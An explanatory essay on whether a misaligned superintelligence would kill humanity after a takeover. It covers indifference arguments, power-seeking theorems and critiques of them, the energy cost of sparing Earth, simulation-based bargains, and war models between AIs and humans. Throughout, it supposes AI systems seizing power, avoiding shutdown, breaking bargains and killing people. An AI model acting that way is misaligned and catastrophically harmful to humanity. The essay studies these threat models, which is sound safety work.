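# Would a misaligned superintelligence kill humanity from malice or from indifference?

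## The argument that indifference is enough

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human, or humanity together, at nearly every mental task. No such system exists yet. Research on its dangers mostly concerns misaligned AI, whose goals go seriously against what its developers intended, and a possible AI takeover, in which misaligned AI seizes effectively all power from humans. A takeover would not settle whether the AI would then kill people, or why.

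Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, argue that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone and would not need to hate people to do it. They mainly attribute this to indifference. An indifferent AI gives no weight to whether humans survive, so people matter to it only as resources or obstacles. Strategic killing is a separate category in which the AI kills on purpose to win or keep power, and it also requires no ill will. A malicious AI values human death or suffering for its own sake.

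Suppose a few thousand people survive a takeover on a remote island. A malicious AI would seek them out. An AI that killed for strategic reasons would leave them alone once they could no longer threaten it. With an indifferent AI, their lives would depend on whether it had a use for the island, the air above it or the sunlight falling on it.

All of this assumes that the takeover has already happened. The likelihood of a takeover is a separate question. Someone can think a takeover very unlikely and still agree that it would be lethal, or expect one and think that people would survive it.

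### "Made out of atoms"

The best-known statement of the argument is in Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), from the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The chapter imagines an AI that has acquired molecular nanotechnology, machinery able to build things almost atom by atom. Such an AI could rearrange the matter of the solar system to suit its goal, without robot armies or blackmail, and the rearrangement would be fatal unless the AI took its effects on living things into account. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ...".

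The idea predates the line. In March 1999 the philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked on a mailing list that if an AI were better off with our atoms, "however slightly", everyone could be dead. Billy Brown (1999), replying under the heading *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, doubted that a superintelligence would care about anything so mundane. Brown argued that moving bulk matter would seem agonisingly slow to a mind running a trillion times faster than ours, and that such a mind would probably leave for somewhere with more exotic physics, such as the surface of a neutron star.

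Yudkowsky and Soares gave the argument its fullest popular treatment in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its fifth chapter discusses what motive an AI would have for wiping people out and why, in so big a universe, it would not simply leave them alone. *Its Favorite Things*, the chapter's companion page on the book's official site, lists two points as central to their answers: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount.

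Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The AI's final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake, have nothing to do with human welfare.
2. More matter and energy would always serve those goals better.
3. The AI is able to take the matter and energy on which people depend, and people cannot stop it.
4. The AI gives no weight to whether people survive.
5. So it takes those resources, and people die as a by-product.

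The premise about ability holds if the AI takes over, which the argument here assumes. The premise that human survival has no weight assumes more than it seems to. An AI with almost entirely different goals might still care slightly about existing people, enough to spend perhaps a billionth of its resources on them. Whether it killed them would then depend on how much of its resources it needed to spare them. Most of the theory behind the argument concerns the AI's pursuit of resources.

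### How people would die

MIRI's *The Problem*, an online statement of the institute's position, compares humanity to crabgrass on a construction site. The builders have no grudge against the crabgrass. Air, water, food, sunlight and human bodies are all matter or energy that a superintelligence could use for something else.

Soares has described in more detail how an indifferent AI could physically kill humanity. It could burn all living things as fuel. Having that energy early would let it think, design and launch its probes sooner, so it could get to a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of reach. Or it could leave living things untouched but enclose the Sun in energy collectors, which would make the Earth freeze.

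An obvious objection is that the Earth holds very little energy compared with the Sun. Soares answers that an indifferent AI doesn't have to choose between them. It would collect both as long as the biosphere yielded more energy than it took to collect.

In making this case, Soares estimated that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square metre in a day, though he said he was recalling the figure from long ago. The estimate is fairly accurate. In their 2018 census of the Earth's biomass, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated a total of about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly all of it on land. Dry biomass weighs roughly twice as much as the carbon it contains and releases some 18 megajoules per kilogram when it burns, so burning all of it would release about 2 × 10²² joules, or about 130 megajoules per square metre of land.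 Sunlight at ground level delivers around 16 megajoules per square metre per day, so the ratio on land is about eight. Averaged over the whole planet, including the oceans, it falls to between two and three.

By the same calculation, burning everything alive would yield only as much energy as two or three days of sunshine on the Earth's surface, an amount the Sun as a whole gives off in under a tenth of a millisecond. The case for burning the biosphere therefore rests entirely on Soares's point about marginal gain. An AI with even a weak reason to spare the biosphere would lose almost nothing by doing so.

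Waste heat is harder to avoid, because an AI could produce it without any interest in living things. MIRI argues that self-replicating machinery, growing exponentially, could make the Earth uninhabitable within months through the heat and waste of its own engineering. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts from the Sun. Thirteen doublings of present energy use would exceed what the Earth absorbs, and a planet that has to shed twice as much heat settles at a temperature roughly 50°C higher. Nobody has evidence on whether machinery could double that fast. If it could, an AI building on Earth would have to take deliberate care to keep the planet livable.

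Some readers expect trade to protect people, because under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the law fails when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker than by dealing with it, and points to horses, many of which were sent to glue factories once cars could do their work. The horses that remain are mostly there because people like them. An AI that could turn the materials of a human economy into something more productive would likewise gain more by overpowering us than by trading with us, and an indifferent one would not keep us out of fondness. MIRI adds that people might build a second superintelligence if left alone, but killing them to prevent that would be strategic.

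### Why almost any goal is supposed to lead there

The argument that a superintelligence could have strange goals and would seek resources to pursue them rests on two theses, both of which Bostrom (2012) put in their standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which can serve any end. An AI might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi for ever. Bostrom argues that the thesis holds even if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who fully understands them, since a brilliant planner might lack the ability to understand them.

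This is a claim about what is possible, namely that a very clever machine need not be kind. It doesn't establish how likely a machine trained by people, on human writing, is to end up indifferent to them, so the premise about goals needs separate support on that point.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems would tend to protect and improve themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom disliked the word "drives" because it suggests a felt urge. He observed that people have no drive to file a tax return, even though filing one serves many goals. His own list of these common means has five items: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better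 technology and resources.

Resources matter most to this argument. People usually stop accumulating them at some point, but Bostrom argues that a superintelligence without rivals would continue because acquiring more would become so easy. Once it could build one self-copying space probe, it could acquire much of the reachable universe with no more effort than that single launch. Even an AI that cared only about one small region of space could use distant matter to compute better plans for the region and build thicker defences round it. Bostrom adds that where other powerful agents already exist, strategic considerations complicate this reasoning in ways we do not fully understand.

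### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They had in mind speculations such as Marvin Minsky's, in which a machine given the goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis converts the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware.

Their model is a Markov decision process: a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward function *R* that gives each state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, one that collects the most reward over time, with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 shrinking rewards that come later. The power of a state *s* is then the agent's average ability to do well from there, taken across many possible reward functions:

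$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here *V*\* is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. Subtracting *R(s)* removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random draw between 0 and 1, a shutdown state with no exit has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to one neighbour has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

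The theorem rests on shuffling rewards among states and counting how often each action is best. In a simple case, an agent can either shut down or carry on and settle permanently in one of two other states. If the three end states are given the values 1, 2 and 3 in every possible order, shutdown is best in two of the six orders and carrying on is best in four. With a thousand other end states, the orders favour carrying on by a thousand to one. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions on how the states connect, if the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many shufflings of any reward function as the second. Optimal agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown, much as most possible scoring rules for Pac-Man would favour not dying immediately.

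The proof covers optimal agents in finite environments that they can fully observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxes the optimality requirement and extends the result to a wide range of decision procedures. Neither proof shows that seeking power leads to killing people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents will accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and they state that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. The count also treats every shuffling alike, whereas designers try to choose a good reward.

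### What random goals would and would not favour

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorem that power would help an agent reach its goals does not show that the agent will pursue power. The claim that it will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is much stronger still. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

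Thorstad raises two further objections to the counting itself. First, suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. Under the theorem, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland, which would make the danger absurdly easy to fix. If a defender replies that a clever agent would see all those states as much the same, then counting states was a poor guide to behaviour from the start. Second, Thorstad denies that having many bad options makes a bad choice likely. A person helping an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour a crime, but it does not follow that the person came close to being a criminal.

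These are good objections to reading the theorem as a forecast. They have less force against the indifference argument, which assumes an AI with no concern for others. In Thorstad's bank example, such concern is what stops him. His criticism does bear on whether training would produce an AI without it.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow raises a deeper objection, granting that the goals are random and examining what they would favour. Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. These desires give each way the world might go a score. The scores are independent of one another, and each has the same average and is as likely to fall above it as below it. In a single decision between any two acts, such as seizing the world's resources and dancing the Macarena, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one.

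Gallow does find three biases. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. None of these amounts to a bias towards resources or even survival. For example, a Sia with randomly chosen desires would tend to play Russian roulette if surviving each round gave her another choice and the safe option ended the game, because playing allows more later choices. The biases can also be slight. In one example with three acts, Sia's chances of picking each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

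Gallow's result depends heavily on the rule that no score carries information about any other. An AI that wants paperclips breaks this rule, since it predictably scores a world with a million paperclips above a world with a thousand. The indifference argument is about goals like this, where more of something is better and extra matter nearly always helps. Gallow's result defeats the claim that almost any conceivable goal leads to seizing resources, but it leaves open whether training instils open-ended goals. Gallow says that finding out will take empirical work.

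*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) takes a middle position. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes, and proves that on several readings of "wider" an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose power. He also proves that no such measure can rank every pair of options, since different agents want different kinds of power. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable wants protection from the few terrible ones, while one that is hard to please wants the means to reach the few it likes. The incomplete ranking matters little at the extreme, because the ability to bring about any outcome at will is at least as good as any other position for every agent of this type. Convergence is therefore most useful for predicting what agents with a real chance of near-total control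 will do.

That is the situation in a takeover. But Tarsney adds that power, as he defines it, need not come at anyone's expense. If everyone at a table will accept whatever pizza toppings anyone suggests, each diner has absolute power over the pizza. An AI that already controlled everything would gain no further control by killing people who could not resist it. It might gain their matter and energy, but then the argument again depends on its premise about resources.

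Other philosophers have questioned parts of the theory that are less directly about resources. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that the leading accounts do not yield the version that implies danger.

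### Goals that can be satisfied

More resources don't help with every goal. Gallow points out that if Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding matter or repurposing your atoms would delay the milk. An AI with only modest goals might have no use for the rest of the planet, however little it cared about the people there.

Bostrom considered an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could recount them to be sure, then build better instruments and check again. Each check would raise its confidence by less than the last, but as long as the gain stayed above zero and it had no better option, it would keep acquiring resources for more checks. This assumes that the AI maximises the probability of success rather than settling for a high one, and that it loses nothing it cares about by continuing, so even a slight preference for finishing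 would be enough to stop it.

Designers might therefore prefer a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan good enough to pass some threshold. Yudkowsky replies that a satisficer may build a maximiser, a second AI that pursues the same goal without limit. Building one counts as good enough because the second AI would very probably reach the threshold, and the satisficer's rule places no limits on what the second AI does afterwards. So a threshold alone is not a safeguard, though this argument doesn't establish that a satisficer is likely to choose the dangerous plan. A satisficer told to get milk has many adequate plans, most of which involve buying it from a shop, and which one it picks depends on how it searches through them.

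It is harder to hope that an AI's goals will be modest enough to spare us if it has many of them. A trained system could easily end up with many goals, as people do. If the contents of a single warehouse satisfied ninety-nine of them but the hundredth was open-ended, the AI would still have a use for the Sun's energy.

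## Whether sparing humanity would be cheap enough to happen

An AI with an open-ended use for energy might still leave the Earth alone if it had to give up almost nothing to do so. Several researchers who think a takeover would be terrible also think that sparing people afterwards would require about that small a sacrifice. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly agree that the sacrifice would be small but deny that this would save anyone.

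### The price in sunlight

Sunlight spreads evenly in all directions, so at the Earth's distance *d* from the Sun it covers a sphere of area 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *R*, catches a disc of it with area π*R*². Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2}=\frac{R^2}{4d^2}=\frac{(6.4\times10^{6})^2}{4\,(1.5\times10^{11})^2}\approx 4.5\times10^{-10}$$

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

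Feeding people would take far less sunlight than lighting the whole planet. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies use 800 gigawatts. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, nearly 500 trillion times as much. Turning sunlight into food wastes most of the energy, but even if only a thousandth ended up in food, humanity would need less than a hundredth of the sunlight that now falls on the Earth.

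Because the Earth moves, collectors closer to the Sun would have to leave a moving gap or a permanent one along the whole orbit. If they steer aside as the Earth passes, the small figure still holds. A permanent gap as wide as the Earth looks from the Sun would take up *R*/*d* of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is almost 100,000 times as much. Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is about 109 times as wide as the Earth. A fixed gap at Mercury's distance that never hid any part of the Sun would take up closer to 0.7 per cent of the sphere, although collectors further out could catch most of the light that passed through it and missed the Earth. The AI can therefore spare the Earth's sunlight by giving up a tiny share of the Sun's output, but only if it designs its swarm with the Earth in mind.

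### "If he wanted to"

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that superintelligences won't leave the Earth alone just because the solar system is so large, as some enthusiasts for rapid AI development claim they will. The Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault will not send you $77, even though he would hardly notice it was gone.

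Yudkowsky says the Arnault analogy supports only a narrow claim: even if sparing humanity would take few resources, that won't save anyone unless the AI wants to spare them. The analogy isn't meant to show that Arnault is ungenerous, or that no AI could ever care about people. If Arnault bought a $77 cookie, his wanting it would explain the purchase far better than his $170 billion would. Random generosity wouldn't help much either. If Arnault spent $77 on one thing after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion things, and there are many more than that to spend it on. Yudkowsky adds that if developers could make an AI want to spare humanity, the solar system would not need to be large for it to do so.

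MIRI's objection about horses also applies to the hope that people could trade for their sunlight. That hope relies on comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky illustrates with two invented countries, Freedonia and Sylvania. Ten hot dogs take 6 hours of work in Freedonia and 10 in Sylvania, while fifteen buns take 4 hours in Freedonia and 10 in Sylvania, so Freedonia is faster at both. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonians work 26 hours and Sylvanians 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries get the same food for less work, 25 hours in Freedonia and 45 in Sylvania.

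But this arithmetic compares trade only with isolation, not with conquest. Suppose that every hour of work uses the same amount of sunlight, and that Freedonia can take Sylvania's sunlight. Freedonians could then make Sylvania's 45 hot dogs in 27 hours, keep all of them and have 18 hours' worth of sunlight left over. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if people could use their sunlight to make more of what a superintelligence values than it could make with the same sunlight.

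### Why a tiny preference might be enough

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, accepts that the AI would need some reason to spare us. In a reply to Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argued that the reason could be extremely weak. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone.

Delay would account for most of what an AI gave up by sparing humanity. An AI that industrialised the Earth as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat, and Christiano guessed that keeping the planet livable would slow it down by more like a month than a year. He treated the energy it could get from the biosphere as negligible by comparison. He also estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to cut the chance of serious trouble from humans to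 much less than one in a billion.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi 2024) cites figures from the philosopher Toby Ord that fit Christiano's range. Because the universe is expanding, a year's delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe, so a month's delay would lose one part in 60 billion. Matolcsi allows that alien civilisations expanding in our direction might claim more, but puts the total loss at no more than one part in a hundred million a year, or about one part in 1.2 billion a month. An AI that intends to settle other galaxies would lose far more from a month's delay than from leaving the Earth its sunlight.

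Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most human societies would willingly spend much more than that on many different goals, such as preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He argues that if an AI's preferences were even remotely as varied, it would not be strange for them to include a slight concern for existing people.

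Christiano argues that an AI would gain so little from using people's matter and energy that even a tiny preference about people would outweigh it. That preference could lead the AI to spare people or to kill them. An AI that slightly disliked humans, or that wanted the Earth in particular for a giant data centre, would kill them even if it gained almost no resources by doing so. Christiano finds it implausible to be confident that an AI would have no preference either way about the civilisation that created it and that it had dealt with from the start. He knows of no believable model of AI psychology that would justify that confidence. He still thinks a takeover could easily kill billions, mainly for reasons other than indifference.

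Soares replied that the essay was only about an AI with no concern for people. He thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem. So he and Christiano agree on much of what an indifferent AI would do. They disagree about how likely an AI is to be completely indifferent, which the sunlight arithmetic cannot settle.

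### A small preference or a small share

Even if an AI cares slightly about humanity, it doesn't follow that it would devote a small share of its resources to sparing us. One critic gives the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. That person doesn't spend 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples, but buys peaches every time unless they get tired of them. If sparing the Earth means giving up a galaxy, that may be only a billionth of what the AI can reach, but the AI may much prefer to use the galaxy's hundred billion suns for something else.

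The critic was responding to Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research and shares much of Christiano's view. Greenblatt answered that his argument doesn't assume diminishing returns or a taste for variety. By slight caring he means caring enough to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources when the choice comes up. He agreed that an AI could prefer people alive and still not care this much. He also agreed that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans, who just happened to be using the matter first. But people often aren't like that, and Greenblatt suggested that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy.

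An AI that would give up at most one star to keep humanity alive would forgo the Earth's sunlight, which is worth less than a billionth of a star. But it would let people die rather than accept a month's delay, which at Ord's rate of three galaxies a year would lose it a quarter of a galaxy, or some 25 billion stars. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources, however much it acquired, would accept both losses. Greenblatt finds the second attitude fairly natural. His critic thinks it describes people and parliaments better than it describes an agent trained with rewards (reinforcement learning). Nobody has evidence about which of these two AIs a superintelligence would resemble.

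### Caring in the right way

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even if the AI does set resources aside, its caring has to take exactly the right form. They make this argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the official site of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI with some humanlike values might lack others that matter just as much, rather than having a weak version of them all.

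Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to it. The AI might then grant every wish anyone made, within some energy budget and with no safeguards, until someone wished for humanity's destruction and got it. Or it might save matter by digitising everyone's brains and leaving them in a simulated world, where whoever first mastered the environment would be dictator until the stars went out. They offer these scenarios as a small sample of the ways slight concern could go wrong, not as predictions.

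The AI's other preferences would also interfere. People who love nature might still eliminate parasites that eat their hosts alive, if they had the power. An AI that liked having humans around would probably want to change some things about them too.

Christiano finds this picture of helpfulness misleading. When a weaker creature hates the help someone proposes, he says, the normal response is to try something else. Respecting others usually includes some respect for their autonomy, and one doesn't need a complete theory of what they would want on ideal reflection to avoid killing them. Soares worries more about changes that people would accept one at a time than about help they would refuse, because those changes could add up to an outcome they would never have chosen. During the exchange, he moved somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep existing humans and warp them rather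 than kill them.

That shift fits the examples, since in several of them humanity survives for a very long time under conditions nobody would choose. An AI that cares in a slightly wrong way may still have a reason not to burn us as fuel. The requirement that it care in exactly the right way is therefore a better argument against expecting a good future than for expecting everyone to die.

### Payment from elsewhere

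An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if someone else offered it something in return. The simplest version is trade with aliens. Before destroying humanity, the AI records everyone's brain in enough detail to run the mind again. Millions or billions of years later, it meets an alien civilisation that feels sorry for us and trades the recordings for something it wants. Storing the data would take so few resources that the AI would only need to expect that such buyers might exist.

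Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. Suppose that somewhere beyond our reach, perhaps in another branch of a quantum multiverse, a civilisation has built AI that shares its values. The civilisation wants people in less fortunate worlds to live, so it decides to make some paperclips on behalf of any AI that values paperclips and spares its creators. An AI that has taken over here works out that such a civilisation probably exists and can predict what the AI will do. It spares us if it expects to gain more paperclips there than it loses by leaving one planet alone.

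Matolcsi's proposal makes this more concrete. The idea goes back at least to a 2007 mailing-list post by Rolf Nelson, and Bostrom later discussed a version under the name "anthropic capture".

1. People succeed in aligning a superintelligence and settle a large part of the universe.
2. They run many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI, convincing enough to fool a young AI that has just taken over.
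3. They watch what it does. To pass, it must prevent the creation of other dangerous AIs, leave people alone and alter its own goals so that it will never harm them. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real.
4. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe. One that fails gets, at best, a server to run on.
5. An AI that takes over the real Earth can't rule out that it is in one of these tests, so it spares humanity in case it is.

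If the AI values each planet equally and assigns probability *p* to being in such a test, sparing us gains it ten planets with probability *p* and loses it one with probability 1 − *p*. It should spare us if 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11 (about 9 per cent). The people running the tests could lower that threshold by offering more planets.

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the same site, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep a bargain with us, since nobody could punish it for cheating. Matolcsi's third step doesn't require the AI to be honourable, because the AI has to bind itself while it is still unsure. By the time it is sure, it no longer wants to harm anyone.

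### Soares's objections and concessions

Matolcsi was answering an earlier essay by Soares, "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things". Some decision theories tell an agent to choose as if its choice also settled what accurate predictors of its behaviour will do. Soares argues that agents who follow these theories cooperate only when it benefits them, and disputes the assumption, sometimes made by the theories' admirers, that they will be friendly to each other. Such an agent would cheat in a game against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock would cooperate whatever the agent did. People who release an AI without being able to tell what it intends are in the rock's position, because their decision doesn't depend on whether the AI will actually cooperate in return.

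He was equally doubtful that the chance of being in a simulation would lead an AI to spare humanity. Whoever runs the simulation might reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for making corkscrews, and the AI would have no particular reason to expect a reward for kindness to humans.

Matolcsi thinks these arguments defeat only weaker schemes, such as asking the AI for half the universe or trying to fool it with simulations built on today's technology. In his own scheme, humanity asks for one planet, offers several in return, and leaves the checking to a future civilisation with superintelligent help. He also thinks the most obvious candidates for simulating this moment in history are descendants of a species like ours.

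In the discussion beneath Matolcsi's essay, Soares argued that the simulations make no difference. However many copies of it the successful worlds ran, an AI that cares about the universe at large would consider only how much those worlds could offer in total, which he suspected was very little. If worlds in which the same people survive make up less than about 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total, or one part in 4 × 10²², everything the survivors own wouldn't be enough to secure a single star for the others. Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that this makes the outcome implausibly fixed, since small chance events affect who is born, who falls ill and how much work gets done. Soares agreed that the odds improve greatly if one counts worlds that split from ours fifty years ago.

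After further private discussion, Soares withdrew his argument that distant rescuers could not aim their offers at AIs that actually exist. He also accepted that the share of aliens who would help because of a bargain, rather than on a whim, is not vanishingly small. He still thinks the scheme amounts to a sale to local aliens, and that whatever followed would be weird rather than nice.

The promise may be the weakest part of the plan. Nobody can now bind the people who would have to keep it, and by then they and their friends will be safe. One commenter compared it to a child vowing to spend all their money on comic books when they grow up. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their fortune on action figures. He also admits that the AI might dismiss the simulation idea, or have goals so repugnant that nobody would agree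 to reward it. The offer would also do little to restrain an AI that needed to kill people to win.

### Whether a stored mind has survived

Soares does not confidently rule out "a small future on a spare asteroid-turned-computer" for humanity, or one in an alien zoo, or perhaps even around a star of its own. He finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them. But he expects nearly every such route to involve what most people would call death, with their bodies destroyed and a copy perhaps run much later, possibly after its new owners had altered it. Replacing humanity with an improved imitation wouldn't count as sparing us either. He compares warning people that they will die to believers in an afterlife warning their friends about lethal dangers.

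Critics in the same discussion objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. To those people, a small but normal human future on Earth is very different from extinction, so predicting near-certain extinction would mislead them if that future was a real possibility.

Whether an AI has spared humanity depends partly on what counts as killing. Greenblatt counts uploading people without their consent as killing them, but not freezing their brains and later reviving them. Matolcsi would give an AI ten planets for leaving people alone on Earth, but only two if it killed everyone and ran their minds on a computer. He would give the two only if his superintelligent advisers assured him that the copies had experiences like those of the originals.

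## Killing on purpose, and outcomes worse than death

An AI that would lose almost nothing by sparing people might still kill them, either to take over or because it wanted them dead. Christiano thinks humanity is more likely to die for reasons like these than from pure indifference.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, also emphasises intent, but he reached that view by asking how an AI could kill everyone. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) describes his team's study of nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change. Firing all 12,000 or so of the world's nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000, so an AI would have to go after the communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of certain very potent greenhouse gases could make the planet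 uninhabitable, but the AI would have to evade international monitoring while it made them. Vermeer concludes that none of this could happen by accident and that the AI would need extinction as an objective.

His conclusion fits a world where people still run governments and inspect factories. After a takeover there would be no inspectors to evade, and Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that the AI would have billions of years to do whatever it planned. The team's three threats also don't include waste heat from a fast-growing machine industry. So the RAND work is better evidence about a struggle for power than about what would happen afterward.

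### Killing to win, or to stay in power

Killing people is most useful to an AI that isn't yet secure. Christiano thinks a fairly weak AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or might see no way to be sure it was safe while they lived. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. But an AI that still needed human allies would have a reason to limit the killing.

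Such a contest might not turn violent, since war destroys things both sides want. Goldstein (2025) examines this in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, using a standard model from political science. Two sides contest a pot of resources worth 1. War destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, and the winner gets the rest. If side A wins with probability *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. These add to 1 − *d*, which is less than the whole pot, so some peaceful split would leave both sides better off. In an even fight that destroys a fifth of the pot, each side expects 0.4 and should prefer any larger share to war.

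Peace can fail if the sides disagree about who would win. If each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from fighting, and no split gives both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and there has never been a war of this kind.

Peace can also fail because AI systems keep getting stronger. Suppose people have an even chance of winning a war now but only one chance in ten later. Fighting now is worth 0.4 to them. The AIs could expect 0.72 from a later war, so they would never leave people more than 0.28, whatever they had promised. If most of what is at stake lies in the future, people do better to attack early, and AIs that foresee this do better to attack first. Goldstein adds that human wars often stop at limits both sides recognise, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. AI systems may have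 no cities or civilians of their own, which would make it harder to agree on sparing ours.

The model applies only when the two sides are roughly equal in power. Goldstein says it does not apply to people stepping on anthills, because the losses from fighting approach zero as the gap in power widens.

Even after taking over, an AI could still fear that people would build a second superintelligence. Soares argues that destroying humanity would be easier than watching people closely enough to catch every attempt. One commenter objected that an AI could easily provide several superintelligent guards for each person. Even if the guards used ten times as much power as human bodies do, they would need only about 8 terawatts, or one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output. An AI that cared slightly about people would presumably use that much power to guard them, but an indifferent AI would kill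 them if that took fewer resources. The fear of a rival therefore mostly gives an indifferent AI one more reason to kill.

### Wars in which days matter

In the discussion beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano names conflict between powerful AIs as the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. AIs that cooperate would lose little by waiting two days for our sake, since only about one part in 900 billion of the reachable universe would move out of reach in that time. But if two rival AIs each have an industry that doubles every week, the one that starts two days earlier will be 22 per cent larger than the other, which could decide a war. An AI in that position might strip the Earth even if it would have left people alone in peacetime.

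Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) add in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that AIs might end up in wars that all of them would rather avoid, and that a war that was terrible for people might do the AIs little harm.

Christiano's other leading causes are weak AIs killing people during a takeover and AIs having preferences about something other than gathering resources, such as impatience with any delay. He considers death from pure indifference possible but less likely than any of these. Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the cause Christiano considers most likely would mostly not apply.

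Many of the deaths in Christiano's account would still be side effects. Like an indifferent AI, one that ruins the climate to outbuild a rival isn't trying to kill people. But while an AI's slight concern for people might save them in peacetime, it would not save them if the AI were fighting for its survival.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt put numbers on these causes in 2025, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If AI takes over, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent and expects about half the people now alive to die. By extinction he means that the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years. He warns that the notes are low-effort and the topic very speculative, and all the inputs are guesses.

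| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 30% of people, on average |
| Active wish to kill, or to do something as bad | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
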